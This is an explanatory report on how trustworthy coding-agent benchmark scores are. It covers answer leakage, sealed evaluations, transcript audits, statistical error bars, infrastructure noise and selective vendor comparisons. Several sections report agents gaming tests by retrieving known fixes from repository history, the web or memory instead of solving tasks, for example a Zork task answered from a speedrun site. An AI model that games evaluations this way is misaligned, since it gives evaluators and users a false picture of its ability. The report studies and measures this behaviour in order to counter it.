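| Model and effort setting | Open setup | Sealed setup | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
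| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open setup (91.16 vs. 76.33) but by only 6.0 points in the sealed setup (82.03 vs. 76.06). About 60% of the apparent improvement therefore disappears when the agents can't reach the answers. GPT-5.5 is 1.5 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the open setup and 1.7 points behind it in the sealed one, although margins that small may be noise.

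Looking up answers also makes extra computation seem more useful than it is. Raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest effort setting to its highest adds 11.7 points to its score in the open setup and 7.7 in the sealed one.

### How far to trust the sealed scores

The most serious objection to Cursor's comparison is that sealing removes legitimate tools along with the answers. An agent without internet access can't read a library's documentation or the source code of a package the project depends on. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect a restriction that working programmers don't face. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this access, because using the surroundings of a codebase well is part of the job.

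In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) offer a way to check. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual in containers with cleaned history, under three conditions. The first gave the agents internet access and the usual prompt, the second removed internet access, and the third restored it but added an instruction to build the solution independently, without using upstream code, later changes or memorised fixes.

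| Model | Internet, usual prompt | No internet, usual prompt | Internet, instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

If the agents lost points mainly because they couldn't read documentation, the instruction should have lowered scores much less than cutting the connection did, because the agents could still go online. For two of the three models, the drops were almost identical. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the drop in the sealed setup came from agents no longer being able to look up answers. The instruction may also have discouraged some harmless reading.

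The same experiment shows that lookup depends heavily on the prompt. Three language models read every transcript and voted on whether the agent had tried to get at the answer. On a sample of Qwen's transcripts, people agreed with their verdict 87.8% of the time. With the usual prompt and internet access, the judges found attempts in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs, depending on the model. Removing internet access barely changed these rates, but the instruction cut them to between 9.8% and 14.2%. When Cursor told models to keep working without stopping, they made more attempts. A lookup rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and an evaluator using a different prompt may get a very different rate.

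Ludwig and colleagues also counted the runs that benefited from solution material. Under the usual prompt, the judges found that 24% to 34% of runs did, even without internet access and with the later history removed. Memory was the main remaining source, so sealing the environment seems to leave a good deal of training contamination in the score.

Cursor's commercial interest is another reason for caution. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for programmers, and its article recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop of any model Cursor tested on SWE-bench Pro, and it trailed Opus 4.8 by 19.0 points in the sealed setup, up from 12.4. Jain doesn't report any human check of the auditor's verdicts, so the 63% figure is less certain than the before-and-after scores, which don't depend on an auditor.

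### Do some models look up answers more than others?

Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, reported in May that some agents had looked up fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, a language-model judge marked more than 12% of the reviewed runs as cheating because the agent had taken the fix from the repository's history. Those runs accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The judge flagged no runs by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 and about 1% of Gemini's. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, so 12% is around 11 runs.

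The Opus 4.6 figure is hard to reconcile with Cursor's finding that sealing lowered the same model's score on the same benchmark by less than one point. If a quarter of its passes had depended on the history, its score should have fallen far more. Opus 4.6 may have looked up fixes it could have written itself, or the judge may have overcounted. Notes on a Datacurve talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), describe the 25% and 18% as attempts to use the history, not as proven recoveries.

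*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, provides some support for the smaller effect. It gives Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7% in a setup that hides the history and blocks GitHub, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. The harnesses differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a large loss.

Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports that Datacurve then had its own leak. It withdrew some results for a rival model because the testers had put the grading tests in place before the agent started, so the model could read them. This account is anonymous and second-hand, and it doesn't make clear who carried out the runs. It also describes the withdrawn scores as extremely low, which is odd, since a model that can see its tests would normally do better. The safest conclusion is that those scores are unreliable.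 A later version, DeepSWE 1.1, added safeguards against agents reading the history.

OpenAI's models seem to gain less from lookup. In Cursor's table, the GPT models score 1.1 to 3.8 points lower in the sealed setup, and Jain notes that newer GPT models don't show the increase that newer Claude models do. But they can still try to look up answers. Adams and colleagues point to a Terminal-Bench run in which GPT-5.4 was supposed to extract a list of moves from a video of someone playing the game Zork, but searched a speedrunning website for the list.

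In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models search for existing answers even when none are available. Gui took 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, removed all later version history, cut off the network and let the agents read files but not change them. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer, and some searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the source code. More models tended to try this on harder tasks. No model tried it on two of the simplest tasks, one of which was correcting a malformed email address. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out the fix by reading the code.

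Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui found one suspicious pattern in its runs, on a task about a broken build script, and considered it ordinary engineering. Gui takes this as evidence that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's auditor found the same model retrieving fixes in most of its successful runs. The setups differ in ways that could matter, including the prompts and whether the agent could edit anything. Gui's study is also small, with three runs per task, and included no GPT models. Given Cursor's results, an Opus 4.8 score from an open setup may still reflect some lookup.

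### What evaluators do about it

No single measure deals with both leaks, and each has a cost.

| Measure | Effect on training contamination | Effect on answer lookup | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove later history | None | Closes one route | The web stays open |
| Restrict the network | None | Closes most other routes | Also blocks legitimate research |
| Audit transcripts | Can catch some recalled code | Catches much of it | Judges make mistakes |
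| Use private code | Strong, while the code stays private | Strong | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Use tasks newer than the model | Strong, until the next model trains on them | None if the fix is public | Needs a constant supply |

The SWE-bench team removed later changes from the history in its task containers and cleaned it further in early 2026. Cursor's copies were older than that fix, so its open scores may include some lookup that an up-to-date copy of SWE-bench Multilingual would prevent. Epoch AI runs its tests offline and removes everything dated after the original issue, so its SWE-bench Verified scores are largely protected from lookup but not from contamination. For SWE-bench Pro, Poolside sent corrections to Scale AI and to the developers of Harbor, a widely used system for running agent tests.

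CAIS gives the agent a fresh repository with a single commit, restores the original only for grading, and blocks GitHub's addresses. It warns that other copies of SWE-bench Pro may still have the leak and that stronger models may find ways around its fixes. SWE-bench Pro scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which copy it used.

Blocking web access is difficult. Adams and colleagues found that parts of the testing process needed GitHub to install software, and some tasks, such as the one with the Zork video, can't be done offline. The line between research and cheating can also be unclear. In a Terminal-Bench task about image rendering, Poolside's agent found a well-known small program that solved a similar problem and took inspiration from it, as programmers often do.

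Artificial Analysis, which removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June, lets agents use the internet but gives a zero to any attempt in which it detects reward hacking. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it has done this since August, first on Terminal-Bench and now also on FrontierCode. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the transcript of every attempt that passes the tests. An agent may install packages and read documentation, and it keeps its pass if it searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself. On FrontierCode, an automatic scanner gives a zero in clear cases, such as when the agent opened the original pull request, and Claude Opus 5.5 decides the less obvious ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of attempts that lost a pass this way.

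Zeroing can produce a very different score from sealing. By Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 achieved only 37% of its SWE-bench Pro successes without retrieving the fix, so zeroing would lower its score to about 32% of all tasks, compared with 73% in the sealed run. Zeroing penalises an agent for looking up a fix even if it could have written one, while sealing measures how many tasks it can solve when it can't look up the fix.

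Audits can also mistake honest work for cheating or miss real cheating. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper about training a small coding agent, warns in its instructions for such a judge that false accusations most often come from mistaking reading a project's past changes, which is normal debugging, for reading the future fix. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, but notes that its transcript tool could still have missed other cases.

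Private tasks avoid much of this. Cognition hasn't released the FrontierCode tasks, for instance, but they involve real open-source projects, so the integrity checks are still necessary. Evaluators can also use new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced an automated pipeline that collects tasks from GitHub for a continuously updated benchmark, which lets evaluators choose problems that appeared after a model's training. But those tasks also come from bugs already fixed in public, so an agent with open internet access may still find the answer.

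## How big must a gap between two scores be to mean something?

Even when the tests are sound and no agent looks up the answers, scores depend partly on accidents of how the benchmark was built and run. A different choice of tasks, a second attempt by the same model, or a test machine with more memory can each shift a score by several points, and the leading models are often only a few points apart.

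### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A model's pass rate on the sample will usually differ a little from its pass rate on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a model that attempts each of n tasks once and passes a share p of them:

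SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 60 out of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 50% to 70%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Tasks | Example | SE at a 50% score | SE at an 80% score | 95% interval at an 80% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
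| 66 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.2 points | 4.9 points | ±9.7 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 731 | SWE-bench Pro, public | 1.8 points | 1.5 points | ±2.9 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The error is largest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so the same gap can be convincing near either end of the scale but not in the middle. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), extra training raised a model from 439 to 474 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, a gain of 4.8 points with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 9.7, so the true gain could be zero. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same model went from 0 to 5 of 66 tasks, a gain of 7.6 points with an interval of 0.6 to 16.5, which excludes zero even though the benchmark is much smaller.

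The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but a model that does well on one Django task will tend to do well on the others. Miller recommends a correction for related questions, which tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correction may matter less for code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared ten models on 280 coding problems from 140 repositories, using one test that treated the problems as independent and another that resampled whole repositories. In each test, 26 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, and 25 of those pairs were the same. But no repository supplied more than five problems. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from at most 12 projects, so its true standard errors are probably larger than the ones in the table.

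### What changes from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies when the same test is repeated. They tested 12 combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each word.) They ran each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a single score from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

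Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one Django task, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Those two runs were at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences, and the scores at temperature 0 varied about as much as the other scores. In any case, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model being tested. Bjarnason and colleagues' results support him. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, averaged 31.4% at its recommended setting and 20.4% at temperature 0.

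Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

Each model needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median σ of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs per model for a 2-point gap and 36 for a 1-point gap.

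The models in this study are far weaker than today's best, and the strongest averaged about 64%. A model that solves nearly everything has less room to vary, so its scores on the same 500 tasks may be steadier. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. If a model is as inconsistent per task on a 66-task benchmark as the median combination was on the 500 tasks, its score will have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

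A score can also stay the same while the set of solved tasks changes. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, ran an unchanged agent twice, three days apart, on the same simulated customer-service tasks. The overall score did not change, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points on that benchmark as noise.

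### Better on these tasks, or better on new ones?

Comparing two models can mean asking which does better on the benchmark's own tasks, or which would do better on new tasks of the same kind. People choosing a model usually want to know about new tasks. The two comparisons have different margins of error, and repeated runs reduce the margin much more for the benchmark's own tasks.

Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts. If a model attempts each task K times, then

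variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

The variance is the square of the standard error. V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. When estimating the model's performance on the benchmark's own tasks, only V_runs matters, and enough attempts can shrink its contribution almost to zero. Estimating performance on new tasks also brings in V_tasks, whose contribution shrinks only with more tasks.

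Devstral-2, the strongest model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. After one run, the standard error is 1.1 points for the same 500 tasks and 2.2 points for new tasks. Averaging ten runs reduces the error for the 500 tasks to about 0.35 points, but the error for new tasks only to 1.9. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave the error for new tasks at about 1.85.

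Repeating runs helps more when a model's scores vary more between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, even unlimited runs would only cut the error for new tasks from 2.1 points to 1.5. The estimate of 9 runs for a 2-point gap therefore applies only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and doesn't give 80% confidence that the gap would appear on other repositories.

Published margins of error often cover only one kind of uncertainty. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents tuning machine-learning models, reports uncertainty from the choice of tasks separately from variation between runs. It warns that for agents run only once, its intervals reflect the choice of tasks and don't indicate how much a second run would differ.

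### Comparing two models task by task

The simplest way to compare two scores is to combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

This formula works for two models tested on different sets of tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, part of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out in the difference, because some tasks are easy for almost every model and others are hard for almost every model. The formula doesn't account for this.

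McNemar's test uses this by counting only the tasks on which the two models disagree, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains. In an invented example, model A solves 60 of 100 tasks, and models B and C each solve 52.

| Comparison | Both solve | Only A solves | Only the rival solves | Neither solves | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 10 | 2 | 38 | 0.04 |
| A and C | 32 | 28 | 20 | 20 | 0.31 |

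A and B disagree on 12 tasks, which split 10 to 2 in A's favor. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.04. This probability is the p-value, and it is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. A and C disagree on 48 tasks, and a 28 to 20 split is quite likely by chance. A leads both rivals by 8 points, but only its lead over B is reasonably good evidence of a difference. The simple formula gives a standard error of 7 points for both comparisons, so it would not have shown this.

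The test also sets a minimum gap that a benchmark can detect. If all the disagreements favour the same model, five of them give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so a lead must be at least six tasks to be significant at the 0.05 level. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) expresses this minimum as 6/n, where n is the number of tasks, which is 9.1 points on 66 tasks, 1.2 on 500 and 0.8 on 731. In practice a model needs a much larger lead, because the weaker model nearly always solves some tasks that the stronger one misses. The minimum for a 48-task sample of SWE-bench is 12.5 points, but in simulations based on how often real agents disagreed, the true gap had to be 20.7 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

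*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied McNemar's test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which lists results for each task. The top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They disagreed on 36, with each solving 18 that the other missed. The team then compared adjacent entries in the top 30. None of the 29 pairs showed a significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The typical pair was one task apart and disagreed on 61 tasks. With that many disagreements, a lead would need to be about 16 tasks, or just over 3 points, to be significant.

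Entries further apart are easier to separate. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top 30, 194 differed significantly. Testing that many pairs produces some false alarms, and only 41 differences remained significant after a strict correction for this. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their rule puts the first eight entries, with scores from 76.4% to 79.2%, in the top tier. Being in the same tier doesn't show that two entries are equally good, because there may have been too few tasks to tell them apart. The results also use only one submitted set of answers per entry, so they can't show how much an entry's score would change if its developers ran it again.

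Removing the tasks that every leading agent solves or fails doesn't help distinguish agents with similar scores. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents on the 209 tasks that divided the top 20, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but neighbours in the ranking still didn't differ significantly, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which two agents agree. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be impractical, since separating the typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 tasks.

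Benchmarks can separate today's models when the differences are large enough. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* sorted its ten models into four groups, with Claude Opus 5.5 first, Opus 5 second, seven models third and Opus 4.8 last. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 was borderline, because it was significant in only one of the paper's two tests.

### Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0

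Anthropic called Claude Opus 5.5 "the new leading model" in its 22 September launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, the company reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 of 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The 8.5-point gap is equivalent to between five and six of the benchmark's 66 tasks.

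Both scores are consistent with an average over five runs, which would mean 219 and 191 successes in 330 attempts. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard instructions also call for five attempts per task.

To estimate whether the gap would hold up on new tasks, start by treating each score as a single run:

- Opus 5.5: √(0.664 × 0.336 / 66) = 5.8 points
- GPT-6 Astra: √(0.579 × 0.421 / 66) = 6.1 points
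- Difference: √(5.8² + 6.1²) = 8.4 points

The gap is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −8 to +25 points. Based on these two scores alone, Opus 5.5 is more likely to be the better model, but Astra could still be ahead. Judging by the leaderboard's figures for run-to-run variation, averaging over five runs reduces the standard error to a little over 7 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

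The evidence is stronger if the question is only about these 66 tasks. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ±3.1 and Astra at 58.2% ±2.8 on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard. It says the margins reflect run-to-run variance but doesn't say whether they are standard errors or 95% margins. They are probably 95% margins, because with five attempts per task, the standard error from run-to-run variation can't be more than about 2.6 points for a score of 64.8%, and all 23 entries have published margins above the equivalent limit for their scores. If so, the 6.6-point lead has a margin of about ±4.2, and Opus 5.5 probably does better than Astra on these tasks when the leaderboard's organisers run them.

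In Artificial Analysis's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, both models scored 59.6%, according to Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche : Claude Opus 5.5 ou GPT-6, lequel est le meilleur ?*, a French comparison published in September. The lead is therefore 8.5 points, 6.6 points or zero, depending on who ran the test. Run-to-run variation could explain part of the disagreement, and the testers may also have used different harnesses and effort settings.

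Results for each task would make the comparison much more informative. If each model had run once and Opus 5.5 had solved six more tasks, the p-value would depend on how the disagreements split:

| Only Opus 5.5 solves | Only Astra solves | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

So a six-task lead would be significant only if Opus 5.5 had solved everything that Astra solved, and a five-task lead could not be significant. With five runs per task, an evaluator would instead calculate the difference between the models' success rates on each task, then divide the standard deviation of those 66 differences by √66 to get the standard error of the gap. A gap of 8.5 points would be significant only if the standard error were below about 4.3 points. The standard error can't be calculated from the two headline percentages alone.

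Per-task results could also show why one model was behind. According to the Terminal-Bench 4.0 release notes, most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that ran past the length limit. A model that loses three tasks by refusing them has a different problem from one that tried and got them wrong. The maintainers keep the benchmark's data on a public site, Harbor Hub, so outsiders may be able to make some of these comparisons for the leaderboard's own runs.

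The same caution applies to newer models. Artificial Analysis later scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. First and third place differ by about two tasks.

### The machine that runs the test

An agent compiles programs, installs packages and runs tests, so its score can depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that errors in the test infrastructure were causing up to 6% of its tasks to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces this to memory and processor limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that went over that amount, even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system was more lenient.

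Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amounts mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources let agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

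On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, the container's memory limit affects which AI model looks better. Some models start by installing a large set of standard Python data-science packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory.

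SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, so the effect there was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It saw the same pattern in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because the service was slower when busy, but did not measure this.

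Averaging repeated runs reduces run-to-run variation but not the effect of hardware. Running a model ten times on a machine with too little memory only shows more precisely how it performs on that machine. Two companies can each report a small margin of error and still get different scores because their equipment differs.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. It bases that figure on the spread of just under 2 points that it saw across moderate resource settings, added to statistical intervals that it puts at 1 to 2 points. But intervals that narrow require hundreds of attempts or more. A single run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, has a standard error of about 5 points. A gap above 3 points therefore still has to be larger than the benchmark's own margin of error.

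Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adopted Anthropic's approach. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that don't affect the final scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Testers who keep those settings should see fewer crashes and timeouts, but their scores will still come from only 66 tasks.

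## Does a vendor's comparison table compare like with like?

A vendor's comparison table usually compares like with like only in part. It shows the vendor's own model next to its rivals, but different people often produced the columns with different settings. A score depends on the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the version of the benchmark, as well as on hardware and random variation. The vendor also decides which results to show.

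Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Some of the scores in the table below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), which quoted them from the launch. The others come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took them from Anthropic's announcement and system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and risk assessment. A dash means neither account gives a figure.

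| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | – | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | – | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | – | – |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 60% | 58% | – | – |
| ProgramBench | 85.6% | 91.2% | – | – |

Fable 5.2 looks strongest as a coding model on FrontierSWE v2, where it leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 points and its own predecessor, Fable 5.1, which scored 56.3%, by 13.6. Terminal-Bench-Science covers scientific work at the command line, and AutomationBench covers business workflows. Anthropic published the AutomationBench results even though Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest.

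The last three rows are less flattering. The 1.2-point gain over Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 amounts to less than one of the benchmark's 66 tasks. The gain on CursorBench is 2 points, and on ProgramBench Fable 5.2 trails Opus 5.5 by 5.6 points and Fable 5.1 by 2 points. Mowshowitz lists these among the results missing from Anthropic's charts, many of which showed little improvement. His list can't be an exact guide, because it also includes Terminal-Bench-Science and AutomationBench, which Hindustan Times quoted with rivals' scores. Anthropic published the weaker results in its 264-page system card, where they are much easier to miss.

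Fable 5.2 scored 74.3% on DeepSWE v1.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1%, according to OpenAI's September table as reproduced by the software company Vellum. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so the gap is worth less than one task and the two models are level.

OpenAI was also selective when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. In press reports of the launch, its direct comparisons with Fable 5.2 cover professional and legal work, while the main coding figure, from FrontierCode 2.0, compares only OpenAI's own Astra and Sol models.

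### Where a rival's score comes from

Companies get rivals' scores for their launch tables by copying the scores the rivals published, taking them from public leaderboards, or running the rivals' models themselves.

Anthropic appears to have copied OpenAI's figure in September, when it compared Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It gave Astra 57.9%, the score The Next Web (2026) had reported from OpenAI's launch. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026) and Vellum both give 57.7%, so OpenAI may have revised its score. OpenAI seems to have copied Anthropic's figure too. Its table gave 55.8% for Fable 5.1, the same score listed in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2.

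Copying a competitor's published score has the advantage that each company has already tried to show its own model at its best. But the two scores then come from different harnesses and machines, and perhaps from different numbers of attempts.

Anthropic compared Fable 5.2's 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 58.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a figure that Mowshowitz describes as coming from a public leaderboard. Snorkel AI's listing had earlier shown the same 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, so either the two models tied or someone attributed the score to the wrong model. The public leaderboard also put Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, 1.6 points below Anthropic's own run. If Fable 5.2 would score lower there by a similar amount, its 9.4-point lead over Sol is slightly too large.

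A vendor's table can also give a rival a higher score than the rival announced. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 64.6% on a science workflow benchmark in OpenAI's announcement. This was almost certainly Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the featured benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's table gives Astra 68.1%, which must have come from another run and narrows Anthropic's lead.

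When a company runs a rival's model itself, it can use the same harness and machine for both models, but it may lack experience with the rival's. Getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts, is called elicitation, and developers know far more about eliciting their own models than anyone else's. The company may therefore have spent months tuning the shared harness for its own model.

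### Harness and effort

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, a neutral harness. The website Agentpedia reports 84.3% for Anthropic's own run in Mini-SWE-Agent, a small open harness. The highest and lowest scores differ by three or four tasks out of 89. Chance could account for much of that gap, but the gap is as large as many leads that companies advertise.

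Harnesses can matter far more on other kinds of task. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents into games they have never played and measures how efficiently they learn the rules. Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the benchmark's standard harness and 97.7% in one that lets developers use their own features. According to Mowshowitz, the 79% was a new record, but the 97.7% was below Astra's 98.6%. Which model is better therefore depends on the harness. Engadget cites memory that persists between steps as one feature that can change the result. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a coding benchmark, but coding agents also work for a long time and need to keep track of what they have learned.

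Sometimes a company changes the harness and the model at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model completed web-browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also updated the Codex harness, and the figure reflects both changes. Customers who use Codex get both improvements, but those who keep their own harness wouldn't get the full gain.

A higher reasoning effort doesn't always produce a better score. The engineer Aleksei Aleinikov (2026) reports Anthropic's results on FrontierCode in *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the second-highest setting, "xhigh", and 45.7% at "max". If the benchmark has the 132 tasks that Artificial Analysis uses, the difference is four or five tasks, which could easily be luck. The extra effort tripled the cost without improving the score.

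Settings with the same name also aren't equivalent across companies. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 at xhigh and GPT-5.6 Sol at max the same score, 67, on its Coding Agent Index. Matching the labels would not clearly have made the comparison fairer. The best approach is to publish the results and cost of every setting.

The training-data company Mercor tested Fable 5 before its June launch on APEX-SWE, its own software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 65.5% and lists the rivals at a mixture of settings:

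- Opus 4.8 at high effort, 45.3%
- GPT-5.3 Codex at high effort, 41.5%
- Opus 4.7 at max effort, 41.3%
- GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, 40.8%

Each score has a margin of about 6 points. Opus 4.8 might have done better at max effort, but effort is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. In Cursor's sealed runs of SWE-bench Multilingual, raising effort from the lowest setting to the highest added only 7.7 points to that model's score. Effort does matter for the order of the other four, because they are all within 5 points of each other.

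Time and token limits also affect scores, because an agent that runs out of either has to submit unfinished work. Claude models improved from 42.5% to 51.4% on AutomationBench with Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz attributes essentially to spending more. If he is right, a fixed budget would have removed most of the gain.

### Attempts, and who picks the best one

A developer can also let a model try each task several times and submit only one of the answers. Buntz (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags*, reports that the Anthropic model scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified in standard runs and 82.0% with parallel attempts, a difference of 24 tasks out of 500. This was larger than the gap between many models ranked next to each other at the time.

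Submitting one of several attempts differs from pass@k because the system has to choose an answer without seeing the hidden tests, for example by running the project's existing tests or asking another model to judge. The score therefore measures both the model and the method of choosing. The result is legitimate for a customer who would pay for several attempts, but it shouldn't be compared with a rival's score from a single attempt.

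A subtler problem arises when a company runs several settings and publishes the best. Suppose five effort settings are equally good, and the company runs each one once on a 66-task benchmark, where a score typically varies by about 4 points between runs. The highest of five such scores will on average be about 4.7 points above the true rate:

expected excess ≈ 1.16 × σ = 1.16 × 4 ≈ 4.7 points

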